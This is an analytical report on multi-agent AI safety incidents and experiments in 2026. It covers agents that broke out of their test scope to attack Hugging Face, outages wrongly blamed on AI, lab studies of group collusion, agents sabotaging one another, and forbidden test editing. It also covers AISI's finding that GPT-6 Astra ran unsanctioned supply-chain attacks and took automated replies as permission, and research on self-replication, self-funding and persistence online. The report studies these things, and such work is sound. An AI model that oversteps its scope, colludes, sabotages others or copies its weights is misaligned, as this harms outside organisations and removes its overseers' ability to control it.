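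The comparison with July shows that size and difficulty do not make a breach inevitable, since both groups were large, ran for days, and faced problems that no model had solved. But the mathematics agents had little to gain from a breach. Nobody had a solution they could steal, whereas the agents taking ExploitGym believed that a stolen record or a look at the scorer might help them pass. The mathematics agents were also meant to coordinate, so they had no reason to build an unsanctioned channel to find one another.

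Smaller groups have also worked within limits, as Anthropic's 45 agents did when they searched open-source code for flaws. Such deployments weaken the claim that agents generally act against outsiders once they can communicate with each other.

They count against it only weakly, however, because a breach enters the public record only if someone notices it, identifies the agents responsible and decides to disclose it. Each of these steps failed or took a long time in the known cases:

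- OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.
- Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three breaches on the next.
- Google's breaches happened in May and became public in September through the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked.
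- AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25 when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, containing almost four million messages, for behaviour it might have missed. AISI thought this necessary, which is a good indication that an evaluator can infer little from not having noticed a problem.

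The absence of reported breaches is stronger evidence that none occurred when breaches are more likely to become known. Suppose the chance that a large deployment included a breach was 10% before considering whether any had been reported. If companies detect and disclose 90% of breaches, the absence of a report lowers that chance to about 1%. If they disclose only 30%, it falls to just over 7%. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably varies greatly between companies.

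A large number of agents can also make a clean record look more reassuring than it is. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so a successful run in one situation is little evidence of what they would do if an expected tool failed or a task turned out to be impossible.

The 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed have a similar weakness. Three organisations were affected, but agents could reach real companies only in tests where the isolation had failed, so the proportion of breaches must have been higher in those tests than in the whole set.

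### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, some people attributed a series of computer failures to AI agents without evidence. Microsoft's email service failed on November 12. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages on November 17.

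Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that AI had probably caused the outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* reports that he relied on an unnamed person in the technology industry, who had suggested that AI systems were repairing code faster than older programs could handle. Mullin also called the outages unrelated and said he was 98% certain that the country was not under cyberattack. His claim was therefore about programming tools overloading other systems, and it does not support the idea that a swarm attacked them.

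Others reasoned from the timing of the failures. T.J. Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable" and that the failures must have a common underlying cause, such as a supplier, an update or AI. *Tech outages*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, went further and compared the spread of the failures to determined minds working together.

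Coincidence is more likely than it sounds. If 300 organisations are important enough to make national news when their systems fail, and each has one serious failure a year, about six will fail in an average week. The real numbers may be lower, and Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, said he did not understand why there were six failures in a week. He thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind them, though he could not rule it out. After the first few failures, people also notice more of them and reporters look for further examples, so a series tends to grow.

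The operators gave separate and mostly ordinary explanations.

| Operator | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| FAA | A data overload and instability after the installation of a router |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |
| NSA | Reduced service during scheduled maintenance |

These are the operators' own statements, and some were unconvincing. The FAA changed its explanation several times, and four days after the shutdown the Secretary of Transportation said the root cause was still unclear. He also denied that the agency's new AI tool had played a part. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected that companies were ruling out an attack while admitting they did not know the cause. His criticism is fair, but an unexplained failure is not evidence of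 an AI attack. Escaped agents are especially unlikely to have attacked the NSA network, because it has no connection to the public internet.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding so many vulnerabilities that organisations had to repair them all at once, which strained older systems. Specialists gave The Guardian a similar explanation and also blamed decades-old infrastructure (*Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears*, 2026). A rush of repairs could make several systems fail in the same week without any contact between them, just as copies of a model can act alike without communicating.

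The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the failures at the banks and the NSA to such repairs. The operators did not go that far. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a bug, and the NSA mentioned only maintenance. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, also uses the episode to argue against strict rules for AI, but it agrees that the outages still need a fuller explanation.

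The speculation led some people in the United States and Britain to panic and buy generators and emergency supplies. The Cato Institute cites reports that bots had spread the claim that AI was responsible. Real attacks in the same period added to the confusion. Unidentified hackers inserted malicious code into Optimizely, a tool that many large websites use, and in October others had taken control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. The Los Angeles Times reports no evidence that autonomous agents carried out either attack.

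Exame had made a similar connection a year earlier. It opened its article on the espionage campaign with an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and pointed to the coincidence in timing while Cloudflare was still looking for the cause.

Showing that agents caused a failure requires evidence connecting them to the affected system. Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's records of its agents provided such evidence for the July attack. No one has published comparable evidence for any of the November outages.

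## Experiments on groups of agents

Experiments let researchers compare what agents do in a group with what the same agents do alone. No incident has allowed that comparison, though the experiments are much smaller in scale. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that groups outperform single agents on some tasks and do far worse on others. Copies of a model easily form conventions, and some models neglect limits in a group that they respect when alone. There is little evidence on overreach itself, because most of these experiments measured the quality or ethics of the work, and few recorded whether agents left their assigned scope.

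### Performance at equal cost

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that when a group of agents outperforms a single query to a model, the reason may be extra computation rather than collective intelligence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out by allowing a single agent as many turns as the whole group combined. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone, as several isolated agents, and in three kinds of connected group: under a coordinator, as equals that debated, and in a mixture of the two.

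| Tasks | One agent | Isolated agents | Best connected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

These are average success rates. The isolated agents' rates in the first three rows follow from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

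Groups improved most over a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could search company filings and news in parallel. The best group's success rate was 81% higher. Groups fell furthest behind a single agent on planning, where each step depends on the one before. To make one item in the game used to test planning, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

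The last two columns come closest to measuring a swarm effect. Connected groups beat isolated agents on all four sets of tasks, by 8 to 18 percentage points, even in planning, where a single agent beat both. Some of this advantage may arise because the experiment joined the isolated agents' answers together without comparing them. Coordination overhead also differed, and Kim and colleagues measured it at 58% for isolated agents and up to 515% for the mixed groups. On the two remaining sets, software repair and command-line work, groups scored between 19% below a single agent and 2% above it, but each score is based on only 20 tasks.

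Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, the benefit of coordination on a given task will shrink as models improve. But the statistical model behind the threshold explains only a little over a third of the variation, and the office tasks don't fit the pattern.

Kim and colleagues also report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from token use, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not measure how many more wrong answers groups gave. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and a 17-fold increase would be impossible in the planning tasks, where a single agent already failed 43% of the time.

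Cemri and colleagues (2025) had earlier examined why groups of agents fail. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they studied seven popular systems for running groups of agents on more than 200 tasks, and often found minimal gains over a single agent. By one count, about 42% of failures came from poor specifications, such as ambiguous roles, and 37% from breakdowns between agents. The rest came from inadequate checking or stopping at the wrong time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites more recent work in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched groups at much lower cost.

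*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models would not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation. An Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Anthropic told some groups to organise themselves, gave others prescribed roles, and put others under a chief executive, but these instructions made little difference.

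The choice of model mattered much more. With 80 agents, those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but incorporated few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview incorporated most of theirs, though largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 also worked extensively on one another's files. The agents produced bad games whichever model they ran on.

Groups can also reason worse than a single agent with the same information. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision, and the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17 to 36%. OpenAI's agents may have failed in a similar way in July, when they kept warning one another about a check that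 the test apparently didn't have.

### What spreads through a group

Agents can settle on a convention without anyone proposing it to the whole group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) tested this with a naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose a name and do better if their choices match. Each agent sees the results of its own earlier rounds. The group settled on M over Q in all 40 runs, and it always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob. It chose F over J in 24 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of a preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

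Separate groups of copies can therefore arrive at the same convention without any contact. Agents at OpenAI built a message board in May and another in July, after a rebuild had erased the first, but the similarity does not prove that anything passed from the earlier agents to the later ones. The experiments used older models such as Llama 3 70B, and choosing a letter had no downside for an agent and broke no rule. The results don't show that a group would as readily adopt a convention that conflicts with its instructions.

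Anthropic tested a more harmful convention by having three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. Cutting off messages may therefore not end coordination if agents can still see the effects of one another's actions. But the instruction to maximise profit already gave the agents a reason to collude, so they did not need to acquire a new goal from one another.

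Researchers have also tried to spread harmful instructions deliberately. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt rules from a document the researcher could edit, and later added harmful ones. Ash obeyed them, removing people from the group's chat server and trying to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

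Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked. Shapira and colleagues do not report that any of them followed its rules, so the case shows only that a harmful instruction reached them. In a different test, an agent refused every version of a request to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents. Caution also spread when one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safer policy.

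Two of the agents also began a project of their own, designing a coordination protocol, after a researcher told them to keep replying to each other. Their exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. In general, the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and tended to ask people for detailed instructions, unlike the persistent agents of July. The study had no single agents for comparison, and its researchers were looking for failures, so it cannot show how often such failures occur.

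Agents may be less credulous when they can easily check a claim. In an experiment prompted by the July incident, Zhang (2026, *The Troy Moment*) had groups of three agents repair software while sharing a message board. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others typically inspected the code themselves before acting on the diagnosis. The agents at OpenAI could not check everything so easily. For example, when a volunteer agreed to restart its machine and did not report back, finding out why might have required another agent to take the same risk.

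The ability to recognise false claims also varies by model. Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic did not tell the agents that a source might be unreliable, so the test is a fair approximation of a message board where anyone can post.

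### Limits that agents respect alone

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with an organisation of agents in different roles, using the same model for both on 12 tasks. Ten tasks involved writing a business proposal in situations modelled on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. The other two involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which misinformation attracted more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge.

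With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations achieved more of the business goals and scored worse on ethics. Both scores ran from 0 to 1. The ethics score measured how well the proposals followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to respect, and how much misinformation the software recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

| Tasks | Change in ethics score from working as an organisation, Opus 4.1 | The same change, Opus 4.5 |
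|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

An AI model graded the proposals, but human raters who did not know which kind of system had written them found a similar gap, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference.

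The agents' exchanges suggest how the gap arose. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, did not consider ethical constraints that a single agent always discussed. When a member raised a concern, others sometimes ignored it and then left that member out of their emails. An organisation can continue without a member that refuses, whereas a single agent can end the work by refusing. This resembles Critch's argument that a group's outcome may not depend on any one participant.

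The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. The organisations that ran on GPT-5 mini barely functioned, because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Organisational structure mattered little across 90 sampled organisations of 3 to 16 agents. In the MasDrift office tasks, by contrast, three levels of supervisors led to about seven times as many unauthorised actions as one level.

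Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. The results for Opus 4.1 support this conclusion, but those for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training of individual agents can sometimes be enough. Neither result directly concerns overreach, because the organisations produced what their clients had asked for, though with less regard for the people affected. Shen and colleagues also compared a group with a single agent, so their results do not show what the same number of isolated agents would have produced.

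#### Agents that learn of another's violation

Zhang's experiment was closer to the question raised in July. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven software repair tasks each, all with contradictory tests. An agent could pass only by editing the tests, which its instructions forbade. Before starting, some agents read that another agent had edited the tests without punishment, while others read that the edit had been blocked and reversed.

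No agent edited the tests in the 104 runs with a mention of another agent's edit, or in the 46 runs with no mention of an edit or a permission. In 52 further runs, agents received a forged message claiming that a person had authorised the edit, and three agents edited the tests. Two of the three were among the seven Sol agents that received the forged message and had unrestricted editing tools. Apparent permission was therefore more persuasive than another agent's example, although three cases are too few to estimate by how much.

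Besides seeing a bad example, the July agents received assignments from coordinators, and at least one agent treated the board's silence as permission. Zhang's experiment tested neither of these additional influences. Its agents were also told at the start that their task was impossible, whereas the July agents concluded this after long attempts.

No edits occurred in the 104 runs, but if the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, or about 35 agents in a group of 1,200. In all but 30 runs, the instructions also stated that another agent's behaviour never counts as permission. For the 30 runs without that statement, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

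The published results for Zhang's 42 live groups count messages, warnings and requests for human help, but not edits to the protected tests, so they cannot settle the question. Of the 21 groups that mixed the three models, 19 recognised the contradiction, compared with 14 of the 21 groups of Sol agents. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

#### Conflict between agents

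An experiment by Anthropic produced much more serious violations. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised malicious code.

Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or remained unresolved. Agents on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out before making peace, so a more capable model was not always gentler.

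This sabotage depended on other agents, since a lone agent would have had no rival. But people had caused the conflict by giving the agents incompatible orders, whereas July's agents mostly helped one another. A peaceful outcome in several runs of the same experiment is more relevant to July. Mythos 5 agents held a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers abandoned the work their users had assigned. The agents put their own agreement, which nobody had authorised, ahead of their users' instructions.

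### Overreach without a swarm: AISI's supply-chain simulation

An experiment that did not study groups also found serious overreach. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that the eventual victims rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

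No real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, so it started with evidence that ordinary methods had not worked. July's agents had similar evidence from their own failures. The test measures overreach under unusual conditions. It provides no evidence of a swarm effect, because Astra itself invented the false identities it used to win approval for its malicious code.

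The 29.2% figure for Astra appears to come from the test before AISI tightened the instructions, though the title of Help Net Security's article could give the impression that Astra defied an explicit ban in that share of runs. After the instructions stated that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. It also often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

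OpenAI, by contrast, reports in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and in its safety overview that Astra is significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may be more careful in ordinary work and still overreach more when earlier attempts at a hard hacking task have failed. Sol may also have begun some attacks that it lacked the skill to finish, in which case the rates of completed attacks exaggerate the difference in the models' propensity to attack. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed that they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

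### How laboratory groups differ from the July swarm

| Group | Number of agents | Duration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main message board | About 1,200 | July 8 to 13 | No comparable group |
| Anthropic's game builders | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | Other models, sizes and instructions |
| Shen and colleagues' consultancies | 3 to 16 | One proposal | One agent |
| Shapira and colleagues' agents | 6 | Two weeks | No comparison |
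| Anthropic's conflicting programmers | 3 | Four hours | Other models |
| Zhang's groups | 3 | At most 50 turns per run | Groups with other members or instructions |

The largest of these experimental groups was about a fifteenth the size of the July message board. Size matters most for studying how ideas spread. In a group of three, an agent can influence at most two others, so researchers can't tell whether an idea would have died out or reached hundreds of agents in a larger group. Small groups also have little need for the specialised coordinators and recruiters that appeared in July.

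How long an experiment runs could matter as much because, according to OpenAI, its agents often turned to less acceptable methods as they kept working. A 50-turn experiment may end before this happens. Shapira and colleagues' agents ran for two weeks but mostly waited for people to tell them what to do.

The stakes were also artificial. Hundreds of agents went to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to help them pass, but none of these experiments gave agents a route to a valuable outside system with that appeal. Artificial conditions can exaggerate misbehaviour as well as hide it. Anthropic deliberately gave its programming agents incompatible orders, and Shapira and colleagues invited people to manipulate their agents.

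No published experiment has used the internal research model, which ran about 90% of the agents that investigators matched to the July board. That model's training in persistence and collaboration may have made its agents more likely to act together. Zhang tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most of the other matched agents. The models have also changed since these experiments. By December 2026, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

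## Whether agents could spread and survive on the open internet

To establish a lasting presence on the internet, agents would need to do more than break into a company's network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's simulation. They would also need computers to run on, a model, money or stolen resources, access that survives attempts to remove it, and a way to keep coordinating while defenders respond. Researchers have demonstrated some of these separately, mostly in simplified tests. No one has reported a group of agents that had all of them.

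| Requirement | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Computers to run on | Shown in part: agents have installed models on servers that researchers prepared, but have not been shown finding enough suitable machines on the internet |
| A model | Shown for open-weight models, which anyone can download; not shown for an agent stealing its own developer's private weights |
| Money or stolen resources | Shown in part: agents have earned small sums and used other people's machines, but have not supported themselves for long |
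| Footholds that survive removal | Shown in part: agents have regained lost access, but not against a sustained effort to keep them out |
| Coordination while defenders respond | Not shown |

### Remote control and self-copying

A botnet is a network of compromised machines that follow an outside controller's commands. AI agents could control one while their model stayed on a few powerful servers. Each compromised machine would need only a small program to carry out commands. A self-replicating model would instead copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) to new machines, along with the software and instructions it needs to keep operating.

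Controlling compromised machines remotely requires far less of them than copying a model onto them. Almost any device can run a small program, but the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that researchers have used in replication tests, take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending the weights at 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half hours, while a one-megabyte program would arrive in about a tenth of a second. The receiving machine would also need graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to run the model.

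The July agents worked by remote control, sending commands to Hugging Face's servers while their model ran on OpenAI's machines. When many of the agents' runs stopped at once, the attack lost its main coordinators before Hugging Face had locked any agents out.

Defenders can cut off a remotely controlled botnet at several points. An AI company can close the account that gives the botnet access to a model, a hosting company can shut down the model servers, and network operators can block the addresses that carry the commands. If the controllers run an open-weight model themselves, there is no account to close, and the model's developer cannot withdraw it after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking skills of private models released four to seven months earlier. Hosting companies and network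 operators could still target the botnet's servers and command channel.

A self-replicating model has no central server to shut down, so defenders would have to remove every copy or stop new ones from forming. It is easier to notice in some ways because it moves very large files and uses processors heavily, but companies that work with AI routinely do both.

### Copying a model to new machines

AISI tests the skills needed for self-replication separately, with tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of AISI's 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. The models did best at obtaining money and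 computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to those machines.

An agent can have a high average score on separate tasks but a low chance of completing them all. If replication had four stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but in the real world every attempt would risk detection.

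AISI's judgment applies to models from 2025. AISI had announced no newer replication scores on its blog as of October 26, 2026, but two other organisations have since tested the whole process.

#### Breaking in and installing a copy

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) reports a test that combined hacking and copying. The prompt told an agent to break into a particular server, find login details there, and install a model and the software to run it. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered a request.

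| Agent's model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |

The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, and any further spread would have depended on that weaker model.

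Copies of Qwen3.5-122B successfully attacked a second server in only 9% of runs and a third in 6%, excluding refusals. For the spread to continue, each copy would have to produce more than one new copy on average. That would require attacking at least six servers at a success rate of 19%, or at least 17 at 6%.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued. They had set each copy's next target in advance, so the demonstration shows that a chain of copies can work but not that the model could find its own targets.

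The servers were also unusually easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and no defensive software. They also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. All had suitable GPUs, which only a small share of servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with such GPUs.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which Air and colleagues contrast with the ten days a typical company takes to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would pass a million within 20 hours. But this would require a million suitable servers, and the copies would have to find most of them in the last few hours.

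#### Running a model on cheap devices

Anthropic tested a way around the shortage of GPU servers. An agent combined the computing power of inexpensive internet-connected devices to run other models, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). One way to do this is sharding, which splits a model into parts that run on different devices.

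Sharding, or splitting a model across several devices, lets it run on cheap devices, but without backups a copy stops working when any one of its devices goes offline. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. If each device could spare one gigabyte, a copy would need 15 devices. If each device had a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, the copy would lose at least one device about one day in seven. The model could store duplicates of its parts on other devices, but it would then have to compromise more devices.

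According to The Korea Times, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the steps in replication but could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. SC Media's *Anthropic researchers demonstrate autonomous AI replication on IoT devices* reports that GLM-5.2 reached every device on the test network in several trials, and that later generations succeeded more often because earlier ones passed on what they had learned. Anthropic projected that smaller models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Its experiments did not show models spreading through commercial data centres.

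Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear. But he told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that the test network was emulated and the break-in was trivial. He also objects to calling a system that depends on sharding self-replicating. His objections matter most for predicting spread on the real internet, where finding and breaking into a device is much of the work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a system that improvised its attacks and needed no central service could be hard to contain.

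Other researchers had already built prototype AI worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes one that learns as it spreads. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes a cheap AI worm that spreads without human guidance, but adds that some experts see no reason to panic.

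#### Whether agents try to copy themselves

All these tests measured capability, because people told the agents to replicate. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment on Claude 3 Opus by Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues (2024). After training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Both experiments deliberately gave the models a reason to copy themselves, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary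 use.

### Paying for computers

Agents that cannot steal enough computing power would have to buy it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine whether an AI system could pay for its own operation indefinitely. The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, call such a system a self-sovereign agent and give it four properties:

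- operational independence, meaning that it can work without people overseeing it in real time;
- resource autonomy, meaning that it can earn and spend enough to keep running without a sponsor;
- persistence, meaning that it can move or copy itself so that no single organisation can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability, meaning that it can change its methods when conditions change.

To support itself, the agent's expected revenue must at least cover its costs:

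E[revenue] ≥ model use + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary technologies already exist, but they have little evidence that agents can earn money reliably. In a benchmark they cite, agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. That 2025 result predates the release of the models in the July incident. They also cite a developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues quote, renting one GPU of the kind that ran the smaller Qwen models would cost $168 to $336 a week. Even if the developer's claim is accurate, the agent might not have earned enough to run such a model.

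Some experimental agents manage their own money. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents hold digital wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites research showing that some of these agents survived under market pressure while others died out. Qu and colleagues note that most such systems depend on selling novelty tokens, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

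An agent with plenty of money could still be easy to shut down. No one can disable its cryptocurrency wallet at the network level, but a hosting company can close the agent's account. To survive, the agent must copy itself faster than defenders remove the copies. Suppose there are 100 copies and each creates a new one every five days on average. If defenders remove 15% of the copies a day, the population grows to about 450 in a month, but if they remove 25% a day, it shrinks to about 22. These figures assume steady rates, but a software update that fixes a common flaw could remove many copies at once and slow the creation of new ones.

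The July agents were far from supporting themselves. ITWeb lists four conditions based on Qu and colleagues' work: earning revenue, holding funds in one's own wallet, buying computing power, and replicating to persist. The July agents met none. By the broader definitions in Qu and colleagues' paper, they showed some operational independence and adaptation, since they worked for days without direction and changed their methods when something failed. They had no resource autonomy, and they did not keep themselves running by moving their model elsewhere.

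ITWeb argues that turning such agents into self-sovereign ones takes "procurement, not research", because a company can already buy everything required. This understates the difficulty. A company can buy a wallet, a payment service and cloud computing, but the evidence doesn't show that it can buy an agent that reliably earns more than it spends and evades removal.

Human attackers don't need their agents to be profitable, because they can pay for the model themselves. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of a simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. This is another reason a human-controlled botnet is a nearer possibility than a self-sustaining swarm.

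### Staying in place while defenders respond

A swarm that reached many machines would have to keep its access after their owners noticed it. Most tests of AI hacking end before this point. AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

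Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, six more than Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later found that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, making it the first model to finish that simulated attack on industrial systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32 steps in tests described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

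The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no active defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success against a hardened network weakens the objection that models can beat only undefended targets. But breaking into a hardened network is different from staying there while people investigate, change passwords and rebuild machines.

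A real foothold has to survive these measures. The July agents returned to OpenAI's package store after it was rebuilt, which is some evidence that agents can persist after a repair, though OpenAI did not yet know the full extent of the intrusion. Their known access to Hugging Face ended once the company locked them out. In early 2026, METR had similarly found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a serious effort to stop it.

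Coordination would also be harder on the open internet than it was in July. The July agents depended on a single package store, which OpenAI could close. A swarm spread over many companies and countries would need other channels to use when defenders blocked some of them. It would also need a reliable way to recognise false messages from defenders, which the July agents lacked.

Agents could meet on public websites, but this would expose them to outsiders, and private infrastructure would need someone to set it up and keep it running. A remotely controlled swarm can avoid some of these problems because its agents can communicate on the model servers, but the whole swarm stops if it loses those servers.

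### Worms and botnets made by people

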